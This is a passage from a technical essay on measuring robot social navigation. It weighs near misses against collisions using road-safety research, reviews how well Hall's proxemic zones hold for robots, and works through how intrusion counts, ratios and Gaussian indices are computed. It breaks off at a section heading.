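Road-safety researchers have argued about a similar substitution since the late 1960s, when General Motors began to study traffic conflicts. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) explains why short crash records are unreliable. A junction that averages four crashes a year takes 25 years to accumulate 100, the number at which most equally dangerous junctions would have counts within 20% of their average. Over three years, chance alone would give most of these junctions between 5 and 19 crashes.

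An agency that treated the worst of these junctions would see them improve even if the treatment had no effect, because their bad records were partly bad luck. Similarly, when an experimenter trains several policies and reports the best, that policy's record is partly good luck. If ten policies all have a true collision rate of 2%, the luckiest will typically show about five collisions in 500 episodes instead of the expected ten.

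Near misses are far more common than collisions, and counting them does not require anyone to be hurt first. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) calls waiting for crashes "intrinsically reactive". The usual model is Heinrich's triangle, which comes from research on industrial accidents. It has deaths at the tip, injuries below them and near misses at the base, ideally with stable ratios between the layers.

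The early evidence for such ratios was mixed, according to the review by Davis, Hourdos and Xiong in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*. Some researchers in the 1980s published graphs in which crashes rose with conflicts. More comprehensive studies found that crashes rose with conflicts in some cases, fell in others, and sometimes showed no relation to them. The road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer proposed in 1982 that expected crashes equal the number of conflicts multiplied by a crash-to-conflict ratio, the same form as the equation for the robot above. Under this equation, conflicts are useful for predicting crashes only if researchers can estimate the ratio precisely and it stays stable from place to place.

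The link between hard braking and crashes does not seem to be very stable. Li and colleagues compared police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, after adjustment for road type and other features. But the coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, so the same rise in hard braking went with a much larger rise in crashes in Virginia. The braking data came from recent months and the crash data from the previous ten years, so the link can reflect only lasting features of a road or its drivers.

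A further weakness of simulated near misses is that they depend on how the simulated drivers behave. In a test summarised in the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, researchers simulated 83 real junctions with traffic lights and compared the conflicts with crash histories from insurance claims. There were about 20,000 simulated conflicts per crash. Conflicts accounted for 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions, whereas a model based on daily traffic volume accounted for 68%. The simulation covered only the morning peak, which put the conflict counts at a slight disadvantage, but the result suggests testing whether a robot's intrusion count predicts collisions better than a count of the people it passed.

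Later work with the same software has not settled the question. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues describe the results as "not consensual" in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*. They note that common traffic simulators were built to study traffic flow and lack some components that safety analysis needs.

More lifelike drivers may help. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated five junctions in Leeds for five hours each, using a model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. They estimated crashes from near misses with extreme value theory, which uses the most extreme events in a data set to estimate the chance of still more extreme ones. A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero. If τ is the threshold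 below which an encounter counts as extreme, the estimated chance that such an encounter reaches zero is

R = (1 + ξτ/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ and ξ describe the spread and shape of the fitted curve.

Liu and colleagues used simulated near misses to predict crash rates at five junctions. When they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the predictions, the results fell within the 95% interval for the real crash rate at all five. When they pooled the hours before fitting, the predictions fell within it at only three. Counting crashes in the same simulator gave far worse predictions. There were no crashes at three junctions, and a single crash at a fourth scaled up to 1,752 a year, when the real rate was 0.67.

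The five-out-of-five result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the real records also contain few crashes and the intervals are wide. A fixed guess of 1.5 crashes a year would have fallen within all five intervals. The formula is also very sensitive to ξ. At one junction, the pooled fit had τ = 1.6 seconds, σ = 0.58 and ξ = −0.34, which gives a chance of about 3 in 10,000. Changing ξ to −0.36 reduces it to about 1 in a million. However, the method gave its highest prediction for the junction with the most crashes, which a fixed guess could not do.

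Liu and colleagues also tried two standard rule-based driver models with their default settings, but the simulated cars never crashed and their near misses could not be used for prediction. Other researchers have had better results with one of these models after calibrating it to recordings from the junctions they studied, but this can't be done for an unbuilt junction. Intrusion counts have the same problem when the simulated pedestrians follow a simple formula.

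Even with realistic behaviour, near misses may differ in kind from crashes. Davis and colleagues point out that close calls and normal driving can come from different populations, so data on one may not predict the other. In the robot example, the planned close passes and the undetected pedestrians are two such populations. We could learn very little from a thousand planned passes about how often the robot fails to detect someone.

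Near misses also differ greatly in how close they came to being crashes. Davis and colleagues analysed five pairs of cars that had braked on a motorway without colliding. They estimated how hard each following driver needed to brake, then calculated the probability that a surprised driver would brake less hard. The expected number of crashes across all five pairs was 0.142, and one pair accounted for 0.138 of it. A plain count would have given all five pairs equal weight.

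Researchers still disagree about what to count. *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems* lists inconsistent definitions and doubtful predictive validity among the unresolved problems. In *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures*, Arun, Haque and colleagues (2021) found that the thresholds for a conflict vary with the traffic environment and the application, and called for more modelling of how conflicts relate to crashes.

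A safety-zone intrusion is probably a weaker proxy for a collision than a traffic conflict is. Most definitions of a conflict require that the parties would have collided if nobody had reacted, or at least that someone braked or swerved sharply, while an intrusion requires only that they came close. The favourable results from road research therefore support counting near misses in general, but they don't validate a 45 cm circle around a pedestrian.

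### A value at every step

If an episode ends at the first contact, its collision record is a single yes or no. The distance between robot and pedestrian has a value at every step, which gives 200 values in a 20-second episode with 0.1-second steps. The second statistical argument for measuring closeness is that distance provides more information per episode, and this is partly right. For example, distance distinguishes a policy that always leaves a metre from one that always leaves 5 cm, although both have a collision rate of zero.

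However, the 200 values are much less informative than 200 separate trials, because the distance changes little from one step to the next and a single awkward encounter affects many steps in a row. Treating the steps as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the result. An intrusion count also discards most of the extra information, since it records only whether each distance was below a limit. The smallest distance in each episode, which is also on Francis and colleagues' list, keeps more of that information.

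Ending the episode at contact can even give a collision a lower intrusion ratio than a harmless pass, so the ratio should always appear with the collision rate. The delivery robot's 10 cm pass gave an intrusion ratio of 3.5%. If the robot instead drives straight into the pedestrian after 10 seconds, it spends about 0.2 seconds in the zone before the episode stops, which is two steps out of 100, or 2%.

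Experimenters can record how many collisions occur in an episode, not only whether one occurs. Francis and colleagues treat the number of collisions that ends an episode as a setting for the experimenter to choose and report.

### A warning before contact

Distance is also useful in training. If a policy is penalized only for hitting someone, it learns nothing from passing 1 cm away, and it has to hit many simulated people before it learns to avoid them. As it improves, collisions become rarer, so it has fewer penalties to learn from. A penalty that grows as the gap shrinks also gives the policy feedback on near misses. For example, a penalty that rises evenly from 0 at 45 cm to 1 at contact would be 0.33 per step at 30 cm and 0.78 at 10 cm. The policy can then learn that passing at 30 cm is better than passing at 10 cm without touching anyone.

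The gradient that distance provides is a good reason to use it in a reward, but a weaker reason to count intrusions in a test, because a plain count has no gradient inside the zone. Training also needs a signal at every step, while a test needs a figure that describes the whole trip. Francis and colleagues advise rewarding a step-by-step measure only if its running total reflects performance on the task, which they say is generally not the case. For example, a robot that takes a long detour to avoid a few steps near a pedestrian may have a better total but do its task worse. Only experiments can show whether a policy trained with a distance penalty also has fewer collisions.

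### Trials with real people

Experimenters can let a simulated robot hit a simulated person thousands of times, but with real people they have to prevent contact, especially around a full-sized car. Francis and colleagues recommend safety layers, which override dangerous commands, and monitors who can stop the robot. They single out policies from which researchers have removed a component to see what it contributed, because these can behave unexpectedly. If the precautions work, the collision rate in the laboratory is zero for good and bad policies alike. To compare results between simulator and laboratory, researchers therefore need a measure that works without contact, such as the distance between the person and the robot or car.

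This is probably the strongest practical reason, but it applies to only some of the research. Kabir and Mysorewala found that only about half of the studies they surveyed ran their policy on a physical robot. In the rest, researchers could simulate as many collisions as they had time for.

Even where the comparison applies, it has limits. A simulator has exact positions, but experimenters in a laboratory must estimate them with sensors, and an error of 10 cm is large next to a 45 cm zone. The safety layer also changes the robot's path, so the laboratory measures the policy and the safety layer together. If the layer stops the robot 50 cm from everyone, even an unsafe policy will produce no intrusions. Experimenters can partly correct for this by also counting how often the layer or the monitor intervened.

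### When closeness itself is unwelcome

The remaining reason for counting intrusions is that people may dislike having a robot close to them even if it could never hurt them. If so, an intrusion is a bad outcome in itself. Francis and colleagues discuss this under comfort, which they define as the absence of annoyance and stress, and cite the view that a robot can annoy people by failing to respect their personal space. This reason avoids the problem of common causes because researchers don't have to show that intrusions predict collisions. But the count then measures perceived safety, so it can't also serve as evidence that fewer people will be injured.

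Some researchers question the count even as a measure of how people feel. In *Perceived Social Intelligence*, Honour, Banisetty and Feil-Seifer list intrusions among the ways to evaluate a robot's social navigation, but warn that counting them "might not validate a social planner", because personal space depends on gender, culture and other factors. Acceptable distances also depend on the setting. Francis and colleagues give the example of a lift, where both the person and the robot have to accept smaller distances than in a corridor.

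Honour and colleagues showed 70 people overhead animations of a simulated robot and asked them to rate its social intelligence. The ratings were clearly lower when the robot jumped a queue or cut into the middle of a group than when it followed social conventions. In an art gallery scene, one version of the robot crossed a visitor's personal space and stopped in front of them, while the other gave the visitor more room, but the ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Honour and colleagues suspect that the difference between the versions was too small, and that the more considerate robot also seemed rude because it ended up closer to the artwork than the visitor was. The viewers were watching outlines on a screen, so the result is weak evidence of how it feels to have a robot 40 cm away. But it suggests that people judge a robot by what it is doing as well as by how close it comes,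 and a robot could easily jump a queue while staying half a metre from everyone.

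## Hall's distance zones and whether they hold for robots

Experimenters who draw a 45 cm circle around a simulated pedestrian are using a distance that Edward T. Hall published in 1966 for middle-class Americans. Applying it to robots assumes that people keep a distance from robots, that this distance is close to Hall's, and that people want the same distance on every side. Experiments support the first assumption fairly well but give much weaker support to the other two.

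### How Hall arrived at his zones

Hall was an anthropologist who studied how people from different cultures misread each other. In *A System for the Notation of Proxemic Behavior* (1963), he explained that he began observing distances systematically when he noticed that the same measured gap could feel close to an American and distant to an Arab. His subjects included foreign students in the United States and older Arabs. One colleague had worked with French people for 12 years and still barricaded himself behind his desk because they came too close.

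Hall believed that people keep these distances mostly without knowing it, so asking them would reveal little. His 1963 paper therefore gives fieldworkers a code for recording what two people do. An observer takes 30 to 60 seconds to note their sex and posture, the angle between their bodies, what they could reach with their limbs, how they touch, where they look, how loudly they speak, and whether they can feel each other's heat or smell each other.

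Hall thought people judge distance by what the two bodies can do. His code records reach instead of distance in feet and inches. Reach is about 38 cm for a forearm, 56 cm for an outstretched arm, and 1 m for someone who leans and stretches out an arm and a leg. Hall took these figures from a small sample of medium-sized people and told observers to adjust them for build.

The idea of distinct kinds of distance owes much to Heini Hediger, a Swiss animal psychologist. Hall's *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) describes four of Hediger's distances. Flight distance is how near an enemy can come before an animal runs, about 500 yards for an antelope and six feet for a wall lizard. Critical distance is a narrow band inside that, where a cornered animal attacks. Personal distance is the spacing some species keep between their own members, and social distance is how far an animal can stray from its group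 before it becomes anxious.

Hall kept personal and social distance in his account of people. He left out flight and critical distance, which protect an animal from its enemies, because he thought that, with very few exceptions, humans had lost them.

Hall worked with the linguist George Trager to find the boundaries between zones. Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from different distances, and they measured the distance whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted. This produced eight distances, which Hall cut to four after watching more people in social situations. He based his descriptions of the zones on observations of and interviews with healthy, middle-class adults, mostly from the north-eastern seaboard of the United States. Many were business or professional people, and all came from what he called non-contact groups, who avoid touching strangers. Hall does not report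 how many people he studied in his chapter on the zones.

| Zone | Near phase | Far phase | What Hall associated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Contact to 15 cm | 15 to 46 cm | Embracing, comforting and wrestling; body heat, breath and a blurred view of the face |
| Personal | 46 to 76 cm | 76 cm to 1.2 m | Being able to hold or grasp the other person, then only to touch fingers |
| Social | 1.2 to 2.1 m | 2.1 to 3.7 m | Impersonal business, working together, formal conversation |
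| Public | 3.7 to 7.6 m | Over 7.6 m | Formal speech, lectures, the space around important figures |

Robotics papers usually round Hall's three main boundaries to 0.45, 1.2 and 3.6 m. Hall placed the 0.45 m boundary roughly where people stop feeling the warmth of another person's body. Inside it, they can also smell the other person's hair and breath, and they lower their voices. A delivery robot has no breath or hands, and usually no face, so it lacks most of the cues that mark this boundary between two people. A 0.45 m limit for robots therefore needs evidence from experiments with robots.

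### Distances for relationships

Hall matched each zone to kinds of relationship and activity, and did not derive any of them from the risk of injury. He did note that beyond about 1.2 m one person cannot easily get their hands on another, and that at about 3.7 m an alert person has room to take evasive action. Neither remark is based on measured reaction times, and neither concerns the 45 cm boundary that experimenters commonly use for a safety zone. Hall had no model of movement, though researchers have since built one that produces zones of about the same sizes.

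The 45 cm limit is also lenient by Hall's standards. If the delivery robot stops 50 cm from a stranger collecting a parcel, it has not intruded on a 45 cm safety zone. Hall places that distance in the near phase of the personal zone, where a spouse can stand freely but another person's presence would mean something quite different. People doing impersonal business keep at least 1.2 m apart.

Psychologists call the area immediately around the body peripersonal space. Oechsner (2025) describes it as a protective space, distinct from the spaces people use for social interaction. It seems closer to the purpose of a safety zone than Hall's zones are, but McCall (2024), in *Proxemics*, writes that researchers have not yet established how it relates to the distances people keep from each other in social settings.

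### Differences between cultures and people

Hall called his zones "only a first approximation" and "not representative of human behavior in general", or even of Americans in general. He wrote that Black and Spanish Americans had very different patterns, as did people from southern European cultures. Distances also changed with the setting. Noise and dim light brought people closer together, and passengers on a crowded subway put up with contact by keeping still and staring into the distance.

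Some of Hall's examples would greatly change an intrusion count. When he asked his students how close a third person could come to two people talking before intruding, the Americans could not give a figure. A German and an Italian who had worked in Germany both answered seven feet (2.1 m). Two students are very little evidence about Germany, but a safety zone with that radius would cover the full width of most pavements.

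Later research supports Hall's caution about his data more than some of his specific claims. In a 2017 comparison by Sorokowska and colleagues, people in Romania, Hungary and Saudi Arabia preferred to keep strangers more than 120 cm away on average, while the averages in Argentina, Peru, Ukraine and Bulgaria were below 90 cm. The Saudi result is surprising given Hall's view that Arabs stand closer together than Americans, though he had said his data on Arabs were too limited for firm conclusions. McCall writes that it is still unclear whether or why cultures differ systematically, and that results on gender are mixed.

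### Whether people keep a distance from robots

People seem to have a preferred distance that they return to when they approach a robot. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann, 2020), 40 people approached a Nao, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot standing on a platform that raised its head to 20 cm below the top of theirs. They stopped 47.7 cm away on average, with a standard deviation of 11.3 cm. Each person approached three times, and the standard deviation of one person's distances was only 4.9 cm. However, they stopped to read instructions on the robot's chest, so some of that consistency may come from their eyesight.

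Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether people keep a smaller personal zone around a small robot. If Hall's personal zone shrank in proportion to the Nao's height, it would run from 16 to 42 cm. The average participant stopped outside that range, which suggests that most people did not fully scale the zone down. The robot leaned back when someone came too close. Most participants understood this as a reaction to the intrusion, but many found it unfriendly.

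*A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (Krenn, Gross and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Walters and colleagues in which 60% of participants were comfortable at the distances people keep from each other, while the other 40% came as near to the robot as a close friend or an attacker would. Walters and colleagues suggested that these closer participants were not treating the robot as a social being.

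Krenn and colleagues saw the same closeness at an arts festival in Linz in September 2020. They told visitors to keep their heads clear of an industrial robot arm on a wheeled base, and explained that it would advance if they gave way and retreat if they leaned in. Most visitors were more interested in exploring the robot than in this game. They held their hands just below the end of the arm or put their faces up to its camera, at distances between Hall's near personal zone and his intimate zone. Onlookers stayed much further back.

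The festival observations are weak evidence of how comfortable people are near robots on a pavement. The researchers judged distances from one day of video, and the visitors had come to see a robot and could walk away from it. Someone who happily reaches for a robot arm at an exhibition may still dislike a delivery robot brushing past them.

### Whether the distances match Hall's

If the distances in the Nao experiment follow a bell curve, about 40% of the approaches ended closer than 45 cm. With a 45 cm safety zone, all of those would have counted as intrusions, even though the people chose the distance themselves. The distances were measured between points on the head and trunk, so the gaps between the two bodies' surfaces were probably a little smaller.

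Other experiments have produced very different averages. In trials at the University of Hertfordshire, people let robots between 1.2 and 1.4 m tall come within 57 cm on average. The average was 49 cm when the robot was handing over or taking an object, and 60 cm when it was speaking or only passing. People let mechanical-looking robots come closer (51 cm) than humanlike ones (62 cm). In an experiment with older people, a small humanoid robot had to stop between 1.6 and 1.8 m away.

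Even published summaries of the same experiment can disagree. Lehmann and colleagues report distances from 0.25 to 0.52 m for a study by Takayama and Pantofaru, while Camara, El Jabaoui and colleagues (2025) give 0.4 to 0.6 m for the same study in *A Rubber-sheet Transformation Model for Personalized Human-Robot Proxemics*. A 45 cm zone is therefore near the top of the first range but near the bottom of the second.

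Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *How much distance do humans keep toward robots?*, reviewed such experiments and combined their results statistically in a meta-analysis. They had to obtain some of the data by email and estimate other values from the figures and text of the original papers, a sign that researchers in this field report distances loosely. Pooling is also of limited use to a designer, because an average of handovers at 49 cm and approaches at 1.7 m would describe neither.

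Context is one likely reason for the spread, but it has received little attention. To address this, Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues ran an experiment with an approaching robot in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*. They varied the size of the room and how much participants had to hold in memory. They also registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

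A robot's manner can matter as much as its size. In *Come Closer* (Moujahid, Robb and colleagues, 2023), 120 visitors to the UK's National Robotarium encountered a stationary robot receptionist over six weeks. Half met it with an "introvert" personality, which had a quieter, lower and slower voice, and the rest with an "extrovert" one, which had a louder, higher and faster voice and different wording. Sensors recorded the shortest distance between each visitor and the robot.

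| What the visitor did | Introvert robot | Extrovert robot |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to the robot | 0.61 m | 1.19 m |
| Stood watching it without talking | 0.64 m | 1.01 m |
| Walked past | 1.78 m | 1.79 m |

People came closer to the introverted robot, and Moujahid and colleagues suggest that they felt more comfortable near it. A simpler explanation is that it spoke more quietly, so they came closer to hear it. This would also explain why passersby, who didn't need to hear the robot, kept the same distance from both versions. Hall and Trager originally used the same link between loudness and distance to find the zones.

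Hall's distance for impersonal business, the kind done at a reception desk, is 1.2 to 2.1 m. Visitors who talked to the introvert came within 0.61 m on average, about half the lower limit of that range. Moujahid and colleagues conclude that Hall's zones do not always carry over to robots, and they propose new ones. Their data are too specific to support new zones, because the check-in kiosk next to the robot gave visitors a practical reason to come near, and the robot could not reliably sense people who were very close. But the twofold difference in distance between the two voices is a good reason to doubt that any fixed distance would suit all robots.

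Camara and colleagues write that people's zones around robots are smaller than Hall's. This fits most of these experiments, though the older participants are a clear exception. The smaller zones do not by themselves justify shrinking the safety zone, because in nearly all these experiments the person walked up to a stationary robot or watched a slow one approach, and could stop the encounter at any time. A pedestrian on a pavement has less control over a passing robot.

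### Passing instead of approaching

Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt, in *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, studied a situation much closer to the delivery robot's. Ten people each walked six times along a corridor 2.5 m wide while a robot approached at 0.6 m/s. The robot began to move aside when it was 6 m away and aimed to leave a sideways distance of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 m. On average, people rated the 0.4 m setting the most comfortable, at 4.25 out of 5.

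Pacchierotti and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that people want robots to stay out of their intimate zone, though they acknowledged that the results were not firmly significant. The experiment could not properly test that idea because all three distances were within the zone's 45 cm limit, leaving no passes outside it for comparison. The results suggest only that 0.4 m is better than 0.2 m. In the formula for the robot's path, distance is also measured from the robot's side to the person's tracked position, without subtracting half the person's width, so the gap between their bodies may have been even smaller.

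The five participants with technical backgrounds, who tended to walk faster, slightly preferred a smaller distance, 0.3 m. Some participants felt the robot's wide, slow detour was larger than necessary, and one said the robot was paying him too much attention. At the smaller distances, however, the robot sometimes barely had to turn, and some people thought it had not noticed them. A visible change of course seems to have reassured people partly because it showed that the robot had detected them, which a distance measurement does not capture.

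### Whether a circle is the right shape

Roboticists usually draw Hall's zones as circles, but Hall wrote more loosely of "bubbles or irregularly shaped balloons" around animals. His notation recorded the angle between two people separately from their reach. Most of his examples of close distance involve people facing each other, so they give little guidance on how much room someone wants behind them.

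*Advancing a taxonomy for proxemics in robot social navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2025) describes four shapes that researchers have proposed for the zone around a person: a circle, an egg with more room in front, an ellipse from models of walking pedestrians, and a lopsided zone that is smaller on the side of the dominant hand. Nahum and colleagues found no agreement on which is best. Of the 34 experimental papers they reviewed from 2020 to 2024, 25 were laboratory studies and only one took place outdoors in a real setting.

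Two 2021 experiments at Eindhoven University of Technology measured the shape directly. Participants stood still in the middle of a room while a robot drove past at 0.35 metres per second, in front of them, behind them or to one side. After each of 24 passes, they rated their comfort from 1 to 7. One experiment, with 20 participants, used Pepper, a humanoid robot, at centre distances of 50, 70 and 90 cm. The other, with 21 new participants, used a broader wheeled transport robot at 60, 80 and 100 cm.

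| Where the robot passed | Humanoid robot | Transport robot |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 5.47 | 5.36 |
| On the right | 4.94 | 5.05 |
| On the left | 4.69 | 4.97 |
| Behind | 4.19 | 4.87 |

Participants were more comfortable the farther away either robot passed, and least comfortable when it passed behind them. The difference between front and back was large for the humanoid (1.28 points) and small for the transport robot (0.49). Some participants said they could hear the robot behind them and feel the floor vibrate but could not tell where it was going. Rating the robot was their only task, so they may have been more alert to it than someone looking at a phone would be.

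Using centre distances slightly biases the comparison between front and sides. A person is wider from shoulder to shoulder than from chest to back, so the same centre distance leaves roughly 8 cm more space in front and behind than at the sides. This may account for some of the front's advantage over the sides. It also makes the result for the back more convincing, because people were least comfortable there even though they had more space than at the sides.

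The researchers then fitted a curve for each direction,

C = 1 + a₀(1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²)),

where C is comfort, d is the centre distance, and a₀ and σ set the height and width of the curve. Comfort starts at its minimum of 1 when d is zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Joining up the points with equal comfort gives the outline of a zone. For the modest comfort level of 3.80, the outline was close to a circle. For 5.55, it stretched out behind the person. A circle may therefore be adequate for a designer who wants to prevent serious discomfort, and less so for one who wants people to feel at ease.

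Experiments in which the robot drives towards the person give less consistent results. Camara and colleagues cite one in which people were least comfortable with a robot that came straight at them and more tolerant of one from the right. Krenn and colleagues cite another in which people preferred the front to the side. In the Hertfordshire trials, the average distances were nearly the same, at 58 cm from the front and 55 cm from the side. The layout matters because a robot that crosses in front of someone is in full view and heading elsewhere, while one that approaches head-on will hit them if it fails to stop.

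These results do not establish the zone's shape for someone who is walking. A walker moves into the space ahead, so it is reasonable to expect the zone to extend forwards. The Eindhoven participants stood still, and their robots moved at about a third of the delivery robot's speed. Copying the Eindhoven outline onto a simulated pedestrian who walks at 1.3 metres per second could put the extra space on the wrong side.

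### Fitting the zone to the person

If individuals differ so much, a robot could try to predict each person's comfortable distance. Camara and colleagues had a Pepper robot approach people from seven angles at 0.35 metres per second. Each person said "stop" when the robot was at a comfortable distance, and an experimenter stopped it by remote control. A half-second delay in stopping it would have shortened the measured distance by about 17 cm, a large error when the distances are around 50 cm.

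They fitted a curved surface, which they call a rubber sheet, to the results. With the angle of approach as the only input, the formula predicts about 47 cm from the front and 51 to 60 cm from diagonally behind. That agrees with the Eindhoven finding that people want more room behind them. But the angle was almost useless for predicting individual distances. On test data, the formula's typical error was 28 cm, slightly worse than predicting the average distance every time.

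Adding height improved the predictions a little, and separate models for men and women did better. The best model predicted women's distances from their age and height. It accounted for 47% of the variation and had a typical error of 18.5 cm. The equivalent model for men accounted for 28%. These figures come from only 11 women and 9 men, because the researchers excluded nine of the original 29 participants for incomplete data, extreme distances or testing the robot instead of following instructions. Some of those excluded may have been the people most willing to let a robot come close.

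The test may also have been too easy. Camara and colleagues fitted each model to 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, but they do not say whether they split the data by person or by measurement. Each person contributed seven measurements. If some of a person's measurements were used for fitting and the rest for testing, age and height would have been almost enough to identify that person, and the model could have done well by reproducing their usual distance. It could be much less accurate for people who were not in the fitting data.

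## How an intrusion is computed

Once an experimenter has chosen a safety zone, a short program measures a distance at every time step, compares it with a threshold and records whether the robot is inside the zone. It then adds up these records over time and people to get the intrusion count. Researchers make different choices at each stage, so the count for the same pass can range from no time steps to nearly all of them.

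### One pass, several results

Suppose a robot and a person are both discs with a radius of 0.3 m, and the robot passes without touching the person. The simulator records ten steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre distance (m) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Surface distance (m) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

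The number of steps inside the zone depends on the threshold and on which distance the program compares with it.

| Threshold | Steps inside, by surface distance | Steps inside, by centre distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 m | 5 | 0 |
| 1.2 m | 9 | 5 |

As with the delivery robot, a 0.45 m threshold between centres detects nothing before contact, because the bodies touch when their centres are 0.6 m apart. A 1.2 m threshold between centres does give a warning, but only when the gap between the bodies is down to 0.6 m.

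Even the choice between "less than" and "at most" can change the count. With a threshold of 0.25 m between surfaces, steps 4 and 6 lie exactly on the boundary, so one step is inside the zone under "less than" and three are under "at most".

The five steps within 0.45 m are consecutive, so they count as one entry. Recording the same pass twice as often would give about ten steps inside the zone but still one entry.

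### From distances to scores

Let dᵢ(t) be the distance between the robot and person i at step t, r the threshold, and T the number of steps in the episode. The basic record is

Iᵢ(t) = 1 if dᵢ(t) < r, and 0 otherwise.

An entry is a step inside the zone that follows a step outside it:

number of entries = Σᵢ Σₜ Iᵢ(t) × [1 − Iᵢ(t − 1)],

where Iᵢ(0) = 0, so a robot that starts inside a zone enters it at step 1. Like the number of contacts in a collision count, the number of entries is sensitive to small wobbles. A robot that drifts from 44 cm to 46 cm and back makes two entries into a 45 cm zone.

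The intrusion ratio ignores such wobbles because it counts time:

intrusion ratio = (1/T) Σₜ maxᵢ Iᵢ(t).

The maximum is 1 whenever the robot is inside at least one person's zone. For the example pass, the ratio at 0.45 m between surfaces is 50%.

Both formulas are useful only if the experimenter applies the threshold consistently. *Socially-Aware Navigation* (2019) compares three planners, using 1.2 m as the limit of personal space. It reports five intrusions for a conventional planner and none for the other two. One of those two kept an average sideways distance of only 1.01 m, which is inside the limit. A note under the table mentions this, but the table still lists zero intrusions for that planner.

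The minimum distance is the smallest dᵢ(t) in an episode. It needs no threshold, but it describes a single moment. Researchers usually average it over episodes, but "average minimum distance" can also mean the distance to the nearest person at each step, averaged over all steps. In the example, the minimum surface distance is 0.1 m and the average over steps is 0.61 m. *RESONATE* (2026), a real-world testbed for service robots, and *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) both list an average minimum distance to the closest person, which could have either meaning.

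Kabir and Mysorewala also describe a measure of how close the robot comes while it is intruding:

mean distance during intrusions = Σₜ I(t) d(t) / Σₜ I(t),

where d(t) is the distance to the nearest person and I(t) records whether the robot is inside that person's zone. A larger value is supposed to be better, but a robot can improve its behaviour and get a smaller one. In the example, the mean is 0.28 m for the five steps within 0.45 m. If the robot changed its path so that it stayed outside the zone at steps 3 and 7, the mean over the remaining three steps would fall to 0.2 m. The robot would have spent less time close to the person and received a worse score. The measure therefore makes sense only next to the intrusion ratio.

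### Adding up over people

In a crowd, the experimenter also has to decide how much weight each person gets. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) weights everyone equally. Its zone entry ratio is

people who were inside the zone at some point / all people in all episodes,

and its zone time ratio is the average share of time that a person spends in the zone.

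Suppose the example pass takes place in a hall with 20 people, and the robot comes near only one of them. At 0.45 m between surfaces, the intrusion ratio is 50%, the zone entry ratio is 5% and the zone time ratio is 2.5%. Another 20 people standing in a far corner would halve the last two figures, even if the robot behaved the same way. These two ratios are therefore useful for comparing robots only when the crowd is the same.

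*Metrics vs Surveys* and *RESONATE* report the share of time the robot spends in each of Hall's four zones, which avoids choosing a single threshold. The shares still depend on whether distance is measured between surfaces or centres. With surface distance, the robot in the example spends 50% of its time in the intimate zone, 40% in the personal zone and 10% in the social zone. With centre distance, it spends no time in the intimate zone and 50% in each of the personal and social zones.

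### A Gaussian index of personal space

A fixed threshold treats 44 cm as an intrusion and 46 cm as none. Some researchers instead place a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve around each person, which is highest at the person's position and falls smoothly with distance. For a round zone,

index = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance to the person and σ, the standard deviation, sets how wide the personal space is. The index is 1 when d is zero and approaches 0 far away. An episode's score is usually its highest value. The measure has two names, the collision index and the social individual index.

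In *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, Wenzel and Probst (2025) computed this index for simulated head-on encounters. Two agents started 20 m apart and swapped places. The simulation let them pass through each other if neither gave way.

| Who gave way | Clearance | Collision index | Share of time in each other's personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 m | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| One of them | 1.18 m | 0.03 | 0.11 |
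| Both | 1.54 m | 0.0 | 0.10 |

The index values fit a σ of about 0.45 m, which gives the example pass an index of 0.30 by centre distance and 0.98 by surface distance. The collision index does not detect collisions. By centre distance, two discs of this size have an index of only 0.41 when they touch.

The last column hardly changes, even between walking straight through someone and passing 1.5 m away, probably because the zone is so wide that a small detour barely shortens the time spent inside it. If each agent walks at 1 m/s, 0.12 of a 20-second walk is 2.4 seconds, during which they move 4.8 m relative to each other. That implies a threshold of about 2.4 m between centres, twice Hall's 1.2 m, as if each agent had its own zone and the program recorded any overlap.

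The index is often used with cut-offs, which removes most of its advantage. *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (Bilen et al., 2024) uses two. Physical safety is at risk if the distance is smaller than the space the two bodies occupy, and what the paper calls physiological safety is violated if the distance is smaller than the person's personal distance. For a round zone, any cut-off on the index is equivalent to a cut-off on distance, so the index adds information only if the experimenter reports its value. With a σ of 0.45 m, for example, an index above 0.41 is equivalent to the centres being closer than 0.6 m.

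Bilen and colleagues also vary the size of the zone with the person's mood: 0.5 m for a happy person, 1 m for a neutral one and 1.5 m for an angry one. If these are distances between centres, the example pass would intrude on a neutral or angry person but not on a happy one. The paper describes the figures as distances in one place and diameters in another. If they are diameters, each zone's radius is half as large.

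### Intrusions into a predicted path

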